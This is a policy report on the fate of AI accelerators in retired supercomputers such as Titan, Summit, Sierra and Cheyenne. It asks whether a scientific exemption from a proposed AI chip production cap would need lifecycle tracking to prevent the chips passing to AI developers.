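# What happens to the AI accelerators in retired supercomputers, and whether an exemption for scientific computing would need to track them

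## Background: production caps, scientific exemptions and chips that outlive their machines

An AI accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Training a big AI model takes thousands of accelerators working together. Simulating the climate in fine detail does too, so government laboratories and universities buy accelerators in bulk for scientific supercomputers. A large machine typically runs for six to eight years before its owner replaces it, and many of its chips still work at that point.

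What happens to retired accelerators matters for AI policy because some researchers want governments to restrain AI by restricting its hardware. One option is a production cap, an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators manufacturers may make in a year. A tight cap would also hurt weather forecasters and physicists, so negotiators might add a scientific exemption that lets research computing centres receive accelerators outside the cap. This exemption could lead to leakage, in which exempt chips pass to new owners after their scientific work and are used to train AI models, despite never having counted against the cap.

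No production cap on AI chips, or scientific exemption from one, is in force anywhere. The nearest existing rules are US export controls, which restrict where advanced chips may go but not how many chips manufacturers make. These controls also give officials no way of their own to check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, a gap that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes in detail. Production caps have only been proposed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight detailed proposals for enforcing or verifying international AI agreements and found production caps in two.

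One of the two proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), calls for yearly quotas that governments would divide among their chipmakers through licences. It is modelled partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs from estimates of legitimate demand. The other, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. It is a full treaty text with commentary and deals explicitly with chips that leave service.

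### Why one chip can do both jobs

Engineers mount a few accelerators next to ordinary processors to form a node, then wire thousands of nodes together. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 Nvidia V100 accelerators, six in each of its 4,608 nodes. *Highly-scalable, physics-informed GANs for learning solutions of stochastic PDEs* (2019), which reports on neural networks trained on Summit, describes very fast links inside each node and an InfiniBand network between nodes that lets many pairs communicate at once without blocking each other.

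Climate models and AI training both need accelerators with fast arithmetic, fast memory and fast links between them. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells. Each accelerator updates its own cells, swaps boundary values with its neighbours, and repeats. In AI training, each accelerator typically works through a share of the data, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and swaps results with the others before the next step.

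Alps, the main machine of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, uses the same type of chip for scientific simulation and AI training. It has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which joins a conventional processor to a GPU of the same generation as Nvidia's H100. *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes using 8,192 of those GPUs to simulate the atmosphere, ocean and land on a global grid with 1.25 km spacing. In the same year, a Swiss team used up to 4,096 of them for about three months to train Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Further training for *Apertus 1.5* (2026) took roughly 2 million GPU-hours. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), staff move nodes between the climate, simulation and machine-learning platforms without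 touching the hardware, by changing a grouping label in a configuration file and triggering a reconfiguration.

Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors can build up over many time steps, while AI training works with 16 bits or fewer. Accelerators are much faster at the shorter format. Alps delivers about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second per chip, and an H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A supercomputer that ranks modestly for scientific computing can therefore have a lot of AI capacity.

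That capacity is now usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware with the same peak 16-bit rate as one H100. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, so it counts as about 0.13 H100-equivalents, and all of Summit came to about 3,500.

This measure probably overstates how useful old chips are, since peak rates leave out memory size and software support. *RedPajama* (2024), a paper on an open dataset, describes training language models on Summit, which required recompiling the main software library from scratch and splitting the larger model into twelve successive stages across the GPUs. The team still trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, using 3,072 of Summit's V100s.

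### Three things an agreement could limit

A production cap limits the number of chips made per year. An agreement could instead limit the number of chips that a country, company or site holds, or it could limit how chips are used. The simplest limit on use is a maximum size for a single training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A cap on production does not limit the resale of used chips. Suppose a cap allows a million chips this year, and a laboratory sells ten thousand seven-year-old chips to an AI company. Production is still a million, but the AI company has ten thousand more chips. An ordinary used chip at least counted toward the cap in the year it was made, whereas an exempt chip never counted at all.

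The same sale shows up under a limit on holdings, because it raises the buyer's total by ten thousand, but only if inspectors know that the buyer exists. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and power records can mostly reveal undisguised sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, and that detection gets much harder below that. Summit's chips would fall below that threshold by computing capacity, but their electricity use makes them easier to find than their capacity suggests. A V100 draws up to 300 watts, so one H100-equivalent of V100s needs about 2.4 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for an actual H100. However, a buyer could make the chips harder to find by splitting them among many buildings.

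A limit on training runs applies to chips of any age and origin. But an owner of ten thousand second-hand accelerators could use them for a run above the limit, and inspectors can only stop a run that they know about, so most proposals for limiting training also involve tracking hardware.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. If an exemption also lifted monitoring, one search would no longer be enough, because every exempt delivery would add unmonitored chips.

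### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues combine all three kinds of limit. Their draft treaty sets up a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to run inspections. Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. (For additional training of models that predate the treaty, the ban starts at 10^23 FLOP.) These limits are low by current standards, and training runs on scientific machines have already exceeded both 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The larger RedPajama run on Summit took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, which puts it inside the monitored band. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *Apertus* (2025), nearly seven times the proposed maximum.

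Article V requires any group of connected or co-located AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s at 50 percent utilisation, in a fast 8-bit format, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A thousand would reach 10^24 in under twelve days. Article V also sets a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, which matters more for older chips than the limit on computing speed. Summit's V100s carried 16 gigabytes each, so 81 of them would exceed the memory limit, while it would take 127 to exceed the speed limit.

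Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip through fabrication, sale, transfer and installation in a declared facility, and production would stop at any plant where they could not. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips", but the article does not specify a number. The stated aim of such limits is to allow the replacement of ageing chips and modest growth for approved uses while preventing stockpiles.

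That aim assumes that replaced chips stop working or go out of use. If an old chip instead moves to a new owner and keeps running, its replacement adds to total capacity.

Article V of the draft addresses this. Broken, surplus and decommissioned AI chips count as functional until the technical body has certified their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell components without permission. Any planned transfer needs 14 days' notice and approval. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility. This amounts to lifecycle tracking, in which officials know who holds a chip from manufacture to confirmed destruction.

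The controls are weaker for small groups of chips. Groups below the 16-equivalent line may stay outside declared facilities, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to detect anyone combining them into larger ones. Scher and colleagues considered registering all loose chips but decided against it, partly because they expect few to remain unaccounted for once officials have catalogued the large clusters. That seems fair for a treaty that puts every supercomputer under inspection from the first months, but it would be much less safe if exempt laboratories sold off old machines in small lots every year.

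The draft makes exceptions for certain activities, including scientific research, but not for any class of owner. Application-specific AI research may continue in fields such as climate modelling and materials science. The technical body may also authorise particular activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the 10^24 limit. Sensitive sites may negotiate less intrusive inspection. However, the draft includes "every supercomputer" in its examples of chip clusters that need monitoring, and no article gives research centres chips outside the production limit.

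Other authors have come close to proposing this exemption. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, advise governments to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from any controls, to limit the damage to privacy and ordinary research. That is workable where AI and non-AI computing use different hardware, but on Alps they use the same hardware, so "non-AI" describes only the work currently scheduled. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would exempt sites from further monitoring based on the number and type of their chips, which an inspector can check, though they warn that advances in distributed training could make many small sites useful together.

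So leakage is more of a problem for a treaty that somebody might negotiate than for the one Scher and colleagues wrote. They expect that separate agreements would probably cover the different parts of their text, so a production cap could be agreed without Article V. How much an exemption matters depends on which rules it lifts. If research centres are exempt only from the production count and holdings rules still apply, officials would at least know where each retired chip went. If the exemption also lifts monitoring, or if there is no holdings rule, officials lose track of the chip when the laboratory disposes of it.

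### What can happen to a retired accelerator

A retired accelerator, meaning one that has left its original machine after shutdown, can meet one of five fates:

- **Continued use.** The owner moves the chip into another system. During the Apertus project, the Swiss centre used older Nvidia A100s to prepare data and evaluate models while the newer chips did the main training. Old accelerators can support a large run without taking part in it.
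- **Gift.** Another laboratory, a university or a school takes the equipment. One large holder may become many small ones.
- **Sale.** The chips enter the secondary market of auctions, brokers, refurbishers and online listings, as whole racks or as single cards.
- **Return to the vendor.** The manufacturer or its agent removes the machine and decides whether to resell it, strip it for parts or scrap it. Outsiders may never learn which.
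- **Destruction.** Only this fate removes the capacity for good, and a treaty partner would want proof of it.

A chip can pass through several of these in turn, and a gift in one year may become a sale a few years later.

Leakage requires a working chip and a buyer who finds the old hardware worth its electricity and floor space. Such a buyer is doubtful while new chips are easy to get, and more plausible once a cap has made them scarce. The need for tracking therefore depends on how often retired accelerators survive in usable condition, who ends up with them, and whether their combined capacity would be large compared with what the cap allows. If most are shredded, or if their total capacity is tiny, tracking every exempt chip for life would be expensive and prevent little leakage.

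## Case records from US national laboratories: Titan, Summit and Sierra

Titan, Summit and Sierra were supercomputers at US Department of Energy laboratories, and each ranked among the fastest in the world. Oak Ridge used Titan and Summit for open science, and Lawrence Livermore used Sierra for nuclear weapons simulations. A recycling company shredded Titan's accelerators, except for some that went to another machine as spares. According to press reports, Sierra's were disposed of in a similar way. It is still unclear what happened to Summit's accelerators, the largest of the three sets.

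### Titan

Titan was a Cray XK7 with 18,688 nodes, each with an AMD processor and an Nvidia K20X accelerator. *High-Performance Computing Facility 2024 Operational Assessment* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) lists it as in production from May 2013 to early August 2019. It was still the 12th most powerful computer in the world when it shut down. Oak Ridge wanted the room for its successor, Frontier, and had to tear out the ceiling and floor to install new power lines, new cooling pipes and a stronger floor.

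The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the laboratory's largest open-science machines, published an account of Titan's removal. An outside contractor first drained more than 10,000 pounds of refrigerant, which took three days and filled about 50 storage cylinders. Cray, the manufacturer, did the rest under its Take-Back Program, through which it recycles its own retired machines. Its crew disconnected the power, locked off the chilled-water pipes and cut the bundles of network cable under the floor. They took the heat exchangers off the tops of the 200 cabinets so the cabinets would fit through the doors. Eight Cray employees spent 23 days moving 430,000 pounds of equipment, which filled 15 trucks.

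The trucks drove nearly 1,000 miles to Dallas, where Regency Technologies handled all of Cray's American recycling. Workers took the cabinets apart by hand, sorted the parts by material, and sent the steel, aluminium and copper to a metal processor. Regency shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs to recover their precious metals, and sold the gold and platinum to refiners for a small profit. Memory was the only component sold for reuse.

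Craig Webb, who oversaw the programme at Cray, explained that the AMD processors had no resale value and that the GPUs' custom packaging made them hard to resell. Separating each GPU from its assembly would also have cost more in labour than it was worth. Cray did send some of the GPUs to another of its large machines as spares, so at least some were still useful in a compatible system.

Webb's reasons are all about cost, and none implies that the GPUs had stopped working. A recycler will extract a GPU whenever a buyer offers more than the labour plus the scrap value, and in 2019 nobody did. OLCF gives no prices, so it is hard to tell how far short the offers fell. The labour may not have cost much, though. Eight people working for 23 days is at most 184 person-days for the whole removal, or about one for every hundred GPUs. Detaching the chips from their boards would have added $20 per chip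 if a technician costing $400 a day could detach twenty a day (both figures are only illustrative). The packaging seems the bigger obstacle, because a buyer would also have needed a machine that the GPU could plug into.

Oak Ridge also had reasons not to pass Titan on as a working machine. It needed three cooling systems (refrigerant, chilled water and air conditioning) and drew 4 to 6 megawatts on average. Few institutions could supply that. Paul Abston, the data centre manager, also saw little sense in taking only part of the machine, which he said was "only good for its speed as a whole". Somebody who wanted five of its cabinets could probably buy one newer cabinet that did the same work.

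That last argument would fail if a production cap were so tight that a buyer had to choose between five old cabinets and nothing. Most buyers still couldn't meet the whole machine's cooling and power requirements, but an AI company with its own data centres might be able to.

The public account lists weights, pallets and trucks, but not how many GPUs Regency shredded or how many Cray kept. Cray and Regency may well have private records of those numbers. An outsider cannot account for all 18,688 chips, even though this was an unusually open case, with a public laboratory, a manufacturer that collected its own product and a recycler certified under an international standard. A lifecycle tracking system would need the count at each handover, including the one from Cray to the owner of the machine that received the spares.

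Accelerators can also leave a machine years before it shuts down. Oak Ridge built Titan by upgrading an older Cray system called Jaguar, which by February 2012 had 960 nodes fitted with Nvidia's earlier Fermi accelerators. The laboratory began installing the newer generation that September, and every node in the finished Titan had a K20X. Abraham and colleagues do not say where the Fermi chips went. A rule that applied only when a laboratory switched off an exempt machine would miss upgrades like this one.

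### Summit and its storage system

Oak Ridge planned to run Summit for five years, from January 2019 to the end of 2023. OLCF's *Summit's Bonus Year of Scientific Achievement* (2024) explains that large scientific machines are designed for a limited life because faster technology makes them steadily less worthwhile to run. But when the five years were up, Summit was still the fourth-fastest supercomputer in the United States, many scientists wanted to use it, and its data centre space would remain available through 2024. The Department of Energy therefore paid for another year, in which 108 projects received more than 19 million hours of computing time.

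Titan had to make way for Frontier, but Summit could stay past its planned life because Frontier was already running elsewhere. This suggests that floor space influences the retirement date as much as the condition of the chips. An exempt laboratory under a production cap would have more reason to keep an old machine going, since its chips would be harder to replace. That would postpone leakage, and the chips would be older and slower when they reached a buyer.

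In March 2021 Oak Ridge bought three extra cabinets for spare parts in case Summit ran for a sixth year, according to Abraham and colleagues. It had already added three cabinets in July 2020 for COVID-19 research. The usual count of Summit's accelerators leaves out these additions. NVIDIA's *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Supercomputer* put the number at 27,648 at launch. The COVID-19 cabinets appear to have held 54 nodes with six V100s each, or 324 more accelerators. If the spare cabinets held as many, Oak Ridge acquired about 28,300 V100s in total, some of which had presumably failed. The difference is only about 2 percent, but inspectors who compared the number of scrapped chips with the launch figure would be off by hundreds.

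The extra year also required a new storage system, because the old one, Alpine, was failing. Alpine held scientists' working data in 40 cabinets of hard drives next to the computer. Oak Ridge retired it in January 2024 and began dismantling it that summer, while Summit was still running. OLCF reports that workers removed all 32,494 drives by hand, put them in locked bins and took them to a secure location. There a technician fed them into a mobile shredder from ShredPro Secure, a small Tennessee company. It shredded a drive every ten seconds into metal strips a few inches long, which went to the laboratory's metal recycling programme.

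The same contractor shredded about 10,000 drives from other systems, bringing the total for 2024 to about 42,000. The job took under two months. In 2019, Oak Ridge staff had needed nine months to process about 20,000 drives from an older storage system, Atlas, without outside help. Abston, by then in charge of infrastructure operations, said that the faster job justified buying a shredder for the laboratory. Destroying hardware in bulk is evidently quick and cheap once somebody has removed the parts. At ten seconds each, shredding 27,648 GPUs would take about 77 hours, although a GPU module may be tougher than a drive.

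These reports are not evidence that Oak Ridge also shredded Summit. The shredded drives came from a separate system, and the laboratory destroyed them because they held users' data, which was unclassified but which Abston said the laboratory had a duty to protect. That reason does not apply to a V100, whose memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Summit's nodes did have some storage that keeps data without power (1.6 terabytes in most nodes, according to OLCF's *Summit User Guide*), but staff could have removed those devices and sold or given away the rest.

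It is harder to establish what Oak Ridge did with the rest. Summit ran its last user jobs on 15 November 2024, and staff cut its power and removed its water supply before the end of the year. Abraham and colleagues (April 2025) describe its de-installation as a major activity at the start of 2025. They mention it in a chapter on risk, because workers would be moving heavy equipment through hallways. OLCF's (2025) review of the year's achievements covers research on DNA repair and fusion power that had used Summit, but not the machine's removal. Web searches turn up no account of anyone reselling, recycling or donating its V100s. The laboratory's property records would presumably show what happened to them.

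Titan's history is a poor guide to what happened to Summit's parts, because the costs were different. IBM sold a commercial version of Summit's server, the AC922, and The Next Platform describes an early air-cooled model with four V100s. Other companies and universities could therefore have owned machines that took similar parts, whereas Titan's GPUs were in packaging that Cray considered too unusual to resell. However, Summit's own V100s were water-cooled, so a buyer of a complete node would have needed matching plumbing. Summit also needed 13 megawatts, more than twice Titan's average power, which made moving the whole machine even less likely. Summit was probably easier to sell in parts than Titan, but that does not show that anybody did so.

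Oak Ridge published an exact count of the drives in its storage system, but the public record of Summit's accelerators stops in early 2025. This gap matters because there were many accelerators and all of them were used for open science, so Oak Ridge had no need to destroy them for secrecy. If a scientific exemption had covered Summit, it would be the machine officials most wanted to track.

### Sierra

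Sierra used the same generation of chips as Summit for very different work. Feldman (2018) explains in *With Sierra, NNSA Embraces Heterogeneous Supercomputing* that the National Nuclear Security Administration relies on computer simulation to check that the ageing US nuclear stockpile still works. The agency, which is part of the Department of Energy, has done so since 1992, when the United States stopped testing weapons underground. Sierra was its main machine at Livermore for several years.

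On 14 October 2025, Livermore told its users that Sierra and two related machines, Lassen and RZAnsel, were retired, and warned them to move their files before the storage systems went offline on 3 November (slides by Gonsiorowski, 2025, in *LC User Meeting*). The slides do not cover disposal of the hardware.

According to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which credits reporting by WIRED, Sierra's boards and processors were shredded and its flash memory was ground to powder because the machine had handled classified data. No account from Livermore itself has turned up, so this is weaker evidence than OLCF's description of Titan. The press account is plausible, though, because flash memory keeps data without power, which is a good reason to grind it more finely than the other parts.

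The number of accelerators in Sierra is also an estimate. SlashGear reports that Sierra had 240 racks, and The Next Platform reports four V100s per node. Summit's extra cabinets seem to have held 18 nodes each. If Sierra's racks did too, Sierra had 17,280 V100s, or somewhat fewer if some racks held other equipment.

The shredding of the boards and processors is more informative than the treatment of the flash, because Livermore could have removed the flash and sold the V100s if protecting data had required destroying only the parts that retain it. Either its rules covered everything from a classified machine, or the V100s were worth so little by 2025 that nobody thought them worth separating. Under the first explanation, the laboratory would also destroy expensive chips from a classified machine, whereas under the second it might remove and sell them.

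What happened to Lassen's V100s could help explain why Livermore shredded Sierra's. Lassen was a smaller machine of the same design, retired at the same time, but it was used for unclassified research and had less need for secrecy. If Livermore shredded Lassen's V100s too, low value or convenience probably largely explains why it shredded Sierra's. If it sold them or passed them on, classification was probably the reason.

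### Which reasons would survive higher prices

| Machine | Shut down | Accelerators | Reason for their fate | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | August 2019 | 18,688 K20X | Custom packaging and labour costs made resale unprofitable; few sites could host the whole machine | OLCF describes the shredding of GPUs, the reuse of some as spares and the resale of memory, without counts |
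| Summit | November 2024 | 27,648 V100 at launch, plus later additions | Unknown | Oak Ridge describes the shredding of storage drives and a de-installation due in early 2025; no account of the V100s found |
| Sierra | October 2025 | Roughly 17,000 V100 (estimate) | Classified data | Livermore confirms the retirement; the shredding comes from press reports |

Titan's GPUs were shredded for lack of buyers, at 2019 prices and when anyone could order newer chips instead. A production cap would tend to create buyers for retired chips, and a recycler could then afford to spend more labour on removing each accelerator from its board. Past shredding of this kind is therefore a poor reason to leave retired chips out of an agreement.

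Destruction for secrecy should be much less sensitive to chip prices, because a laboratory that may not release hardware from a classified machine cannot sell it at any price. Secrecy rules would still have allowed Livermore to move V100s from Sierra to another classified system or run Sierra for longer, and with new chips scarce it might have done so. Either choice would have delayed the chips' destruction without adding to the computing power of AI companies.

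It is not certain how strictly officials would apply the secrecy rule in practice. When a chip is worth little, shredding it along with everything else is an inexpensive precaution. If the same chip were worth thousands of dollars, officials might look for a way to clear it for release, perhaps by removing every part that stores data and certifying what remained. The Sierra case doesn't show whether they would, since nobody involved had much to gain from trying. The answer depends on what the disposal and data-erasure rules require and who may grant exceptions.

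Secrecy also makes destruction harder to prove. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires certified destruction but lets sensitive sites negotiate less intrusive inspection, and a weapons laboratory is highly sensitive. China would have little reason to accept an American assurance that Sierra's accelerators had been destroyed, and the United States would have the same doubts about assurances from Chinese weapons laboratories. Inspectors could perhaps watch the shredding at a neutral location after the laboratory had removed the flash memory. They would still need to know how many chips the machine had contained, which the laboratory might prefer not to reveal.

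Classified machines are probably the least likely source of leakage, but they are also the hardest for a treaty partner to check. Open-science machines like Titan and Summit are easier to check, because inspectors could count their chips without learning any secrets. But their chips are probably more likely to leak, because a rise in prices would give the owners a reason to sell.

All three machines belonged to the US Department of Energy, and they were much larger and more specialised than most research computers. A university cluster built from standard servers with plug-in GPU cards would be easier to break up and sell than Titan was. Shredding is not universal even in the United States, where Cheyenne, a climate research machine in Wyoming, went to public auction in 2024. None of the three machines contained chips that AI companies badly wanted, so these cases are weak evidence of how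 a laboratory would respond to a generous offer.

Frontier, which does open science, may be the first real test of what happens to AI accelerators when a supercomputer retires. It has 9,856 nodes with four AMD accelerators each, or 39,424 in all. OLCF expects a faster machine called Discovery to arrive at Oak Ridge in 2028, five years after Frontier entered production. If Frontier retires soon afterwards, Oak Ridge will have to dispose of more accelerators than Titan and Sierra had combined, and demand for AI computing will most likely be far higher than in 2019.

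## Auctions, returns to manufacturers and university reuse

Informed people disagree about what usually happens to a retired supercomputer. Andree Jacobson, who managed a programme that rebuilt old American machines for researchers, told Route Fifty (2015) that most are ground to dust in a big chipper. According to heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars*, operators generally sell the parts or put them to other uses, and only sometimes scrap them. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, says in ITPro's *The long goodnight* that the supplier of a big system normally has the right to dispose of it. Nobody appears to have published a count, and each account may be true of different machines.

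The hardware known to have found new users was mostly ordinary processors and memory. Accelerators appear much less often in these cases. One German centre kept its accelerators running after the manufacturer took away the rest of the machine.

### Public sales

Cheyenne was a climate research machine that the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) ran in Wyoming for seven years, until the end of 2023. The General Services Administration, which sells surplus property for the US government, auctioned it online in spring 2024. It drew 27 bidders and sold for $480,085, according to Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid*. That was roughly 1.6 percent of the machine's original cost, which Jean (2024) puts at about $30 million in *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000*.

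The lot contained 8,064 Intel Xeon processors and 313 terabytes of memory, but no AI accelerators. It excluded the 32 petabytes of storage and the network cables. The buyer had to hire specialists to remove 47 tons of equipment.

Tom's Hardware estimated that a patient seller could get about $700,000 for the processors and memory. The processor part of that estimate looks sound, because ServeTheHome found the same model on eBay for $45 to $50, which makes the full set worth at least $360,000. The memory part is doubtful, because Tom's Hardware assumed 64-gigabyte modules and heise online reports 16-gigabyte ones. The smaller size is more plausible because Data Center Dynamics gives 64 gigabytes as the total for most nodes, and each node had two processors that would normally need separate modules.

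If the processors sold for $45 each, the buyer would have needed another $117,000 from the memory to recover the purchase price, or about $6 for each of some 19,600 modules. That excludes the cost of removal, dead parts and sellers' fees. A parts dealer could plausibly have made money at those prices.

Cheyenne's buyer is less likely to have wanted to run it. About 1 percent of its nodes had failed in the previous six months, mostly through memory errors, and faulty connectors in the cooling system sprayed water. The racks would also need a water-cooled data centre, since their processors are too densely packed for a conversion to air cooling. Irfan Elahi, who directed NCAR's high-performance computing division, told Jean that a new owner would need its own experts because the vendor no longer supplied software fixes. He still thought a smaller company might find a use for it, and one of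 his colleagues guessed that the buyer was a university. The press reports don't name the buyer, though the General Services Administration presumably knows who it was, and no later account of the processors has turned up.

Cheyenne's sale is weak evidence of what accelerators would fetch. Its processors had a combined list price of over $21 million in 2016, or about $2,600 each (research centres pay much less than list price), and eight years later they competed with a large supply of similar parts from ordinary servers. Derecho, which replaced Cheyenne in the same building, will be a better test. It has 328 Nvidia A100s, each with a peak 16-bit rate of 312 trillion operations per second, for a total of about 100 H100-equivalents. That is more than six times the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a monitored facility. If the government sells Derecho as it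 sold Cheyenne, one anonymous bidder could buy all the A100s.

New Mexico had more trouble selling its supercomputer, Encanto. The state bought it for $11 million, and in 2008 it was the third-fastest machine in the world. Five years later, the state had spent another $9 million running it and had repossessed it from its nonprofit operator. By then it was worth a few hundred thousand dollars, according to Route Fifty's *A once mighty supercomputer to be dismantled, sold for parts*. Officials still hoped to sell it whole, but maintenance cost about $1 million a year, nobody seemed interested, and bidding had begun on individual components.

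Data Center Knowledge's *Encanto Supercomputer May Be 'Sold in Pieces'* reports that three local universities proposed instead to divide up much of Encanto, taking ten, four and two of its 28 racks. Each rack drew 32 kilowatts, so the whole machine drew about 900 kilowatts, while four racks would have needed only about 130. Dividing a machine can therefore attract users for hardware that nobody could afford to run whole. The public record does not show whether the universities received the racks.

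### Gifts and loans

NCAR shut down Yellowstone, Cheyenne's predecessor, at the end of 2017. Steve Jones, who runs Stanford University's High Performance Computing Center, was looking for free network switches at the time, and his team applied to the National Science Foundation, which owned the equipment. NCAR reports that Stanford received three switches and 1,080 nodes in 15 racks, along with about $300,000 worth of fibre cabling and the nuts and bolts. The transfer took about a year.

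Stanford put 320 of the nodes into its main teaching and research cluster, 380 into other clusters and 128 into small clusters for classes. The remaining 250 or so seem to have been used as spares or as dead parts for students to practise on. Few other retired machines have such a detailed public record of reuse, but it covers only part of Yellowstone. Jones took one truckload, and NCAR does not say what happened to the rest. NCAR later invited organisations to ask about Cheyenne's hardware too, before it went to auction.

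Jacobson's programme, the Parallel Reconfigurable Observational Environment (PRObE), repeatedly took unclassified machines that Los Alamos National Laboratory had retired and rebuilt them so that computer scientists could experiment at a scale few universities could afford. UNM Center for Advanced Research Computing's *LANL donation adds to UNM supercomputing power* describes one machine that reached the University of New Mexico through PRObE. It was nine times as powerful as the four computers it replaced combined.

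The free hardware was still expensive to run. Jacobson's *Repurposing Supercomputers* puts the electricity bill, which the National Science Foundation paid, at about $1 million a year for each megawatt. Manufacturers had often stopped stocking parts, so each machine came with about 20 percent extra nodes as spares. Nearly 40 local high-school students did much of the labour over six years.

These costs kept most universities from doing the same, but they would not deter an AI company that was short of chips. Jacobson told Route Fifty that a couple of people needed two months to check and repair every computer in a machine of more than a thousand. That is about 80 person-days of labor, which would cost very little compared with a thousand new AI servers. Jeff Broughton of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, a Department of Energy facility in California, said that having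 the manufacturer move and reinstall a complete system could cost up to $400,000. A company with a budget for training AI models could afford that much more easily than a university that is getting the machine for free.

Universities have not always wanted the accelerators. In 2014, Carnegie Mellon built a cluster called Narwhal from 448 blades (thin plug-in computers) taken from Cerrillos, a Los Alamos machine for unclassified research. Cerrillos had the same design as the laboratory's weapons computer, Roadrunner, which linked ordinary AMD processors to IBM accelerators called Cells. According to *New Computing Cluster at Carnegie Mellon Traces Lineage to Los Alamos' Roadrunner* (2014), the university did not ask for the Cells because more blades and fewer accelerators suited its research better. Universities would probably be less willing to turn down A100s, because standard AI software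 runs on them.

Carnegie Mellon received the blades on loan for at least two years under an existing research contract. The Department of Energy therefore still owned them and would have had to take them back or agree new terms when the loan ended. That would have been an occasion to check on the hardware, which a gift does not provide.

The national laboratories also pass machines to each other. In 2011, Oak Ridge retired a small IBM Blue Gene/P called Eugene and offered it to Argonne National Laboratory, which ran a much larger Blue Gene/P called Intrepid. According to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Oak Ridge Computing Facility Donates Eugene System to Argonne* (2011), Argonne could use the donated hardware for software development that had been taking up part of Intrepid. Argonne retired Intrepid at the end of 2013. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility has described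 the science that Intrepid made possible, but not where its racks went. A few may have gone to North Carolina State University, but no document confirming this has turned up. It is also unclear what happened to Eugene's parts.

### Returns to the manufacturer

Parsons told ITPro that for big systems "the disposal rights vest with the provider of the system". The purchase contract lets the supplier take back the machine when it is retired and decide what to do with it. In return, the centre often pays less for the machine. If a supplier expects to make $1 million from the used parts, it can bid up to $1 million less without reducing its profit.

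Under this arrangement, a laboratory with a scientific exemption may have no say in where its chips go. A rule requiring research centres to destroy or register retired accelerators would do nothing if the centre had already agreed to give them up, so the rule would need to bind the supplier as well.

American laboratories have used a looser arrangement, trading the old machine in for its replacement. Broughton called this the easiest and best option, because the manufacturer can use the parts as spares for customers who still run the same model. It works only while such customers exist or the parts fit newer machines. The parts of his centre's Hopper system did not fit the machines Cray was then making, so a trade-in was not possible.

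Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which bought Cray in 2019, is now one of the main companies that take supercomputers back. It runs two refurbishing centres, in Erskine, Scotland, and Andover, Massachusetts. Jim O'Grady, an HPE vice president, told ITPro that they handle about 4.3 million assets a year, find new uses for 83 percent of them and send the rest to recyclers. HPE reports the same percentage for its 2024 financial year, but a total of just over 3.4 million assets. Jackie Rafferty, a manager at Erskine, said the company had recently remarketed 98 percent of one supercomputer and 90 percent of another.

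These figures come from HPE, which uses them to advertise a service it sells. About half of the 4.3 million assets are workplace technology, such as office computers. None of the percentages is specific to accelerators, and HPE does not explain how it counts a supercomputer's parts, which could greatly affect the figures.

The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) used to have its old systems broken up for metal, but it handed its Hawk supercomputer to HPE. Workers dismantled Hawk in stages and shipped the parts to Erskine, where HPE erased the data and tested the hardware. HLRS's *Hawk Gets a Second Life through Refurbishing* reports that HPE refurbished and sold more than 90 percent of it to several customers, including some in aerospace. The dismantled hardware included 4,096 nodes, 8,192 processors and 65,536 memory modules, so memory modules make up 84 percent of the listed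 items. If HPE's rate is based on the number of items, it could have reached 90 percent by selling every memory module while scrapping almost two-thirds of the nodes and processors. HPE may well have sold a much larger share of the processors, but the overall rate is not enough to establish that.

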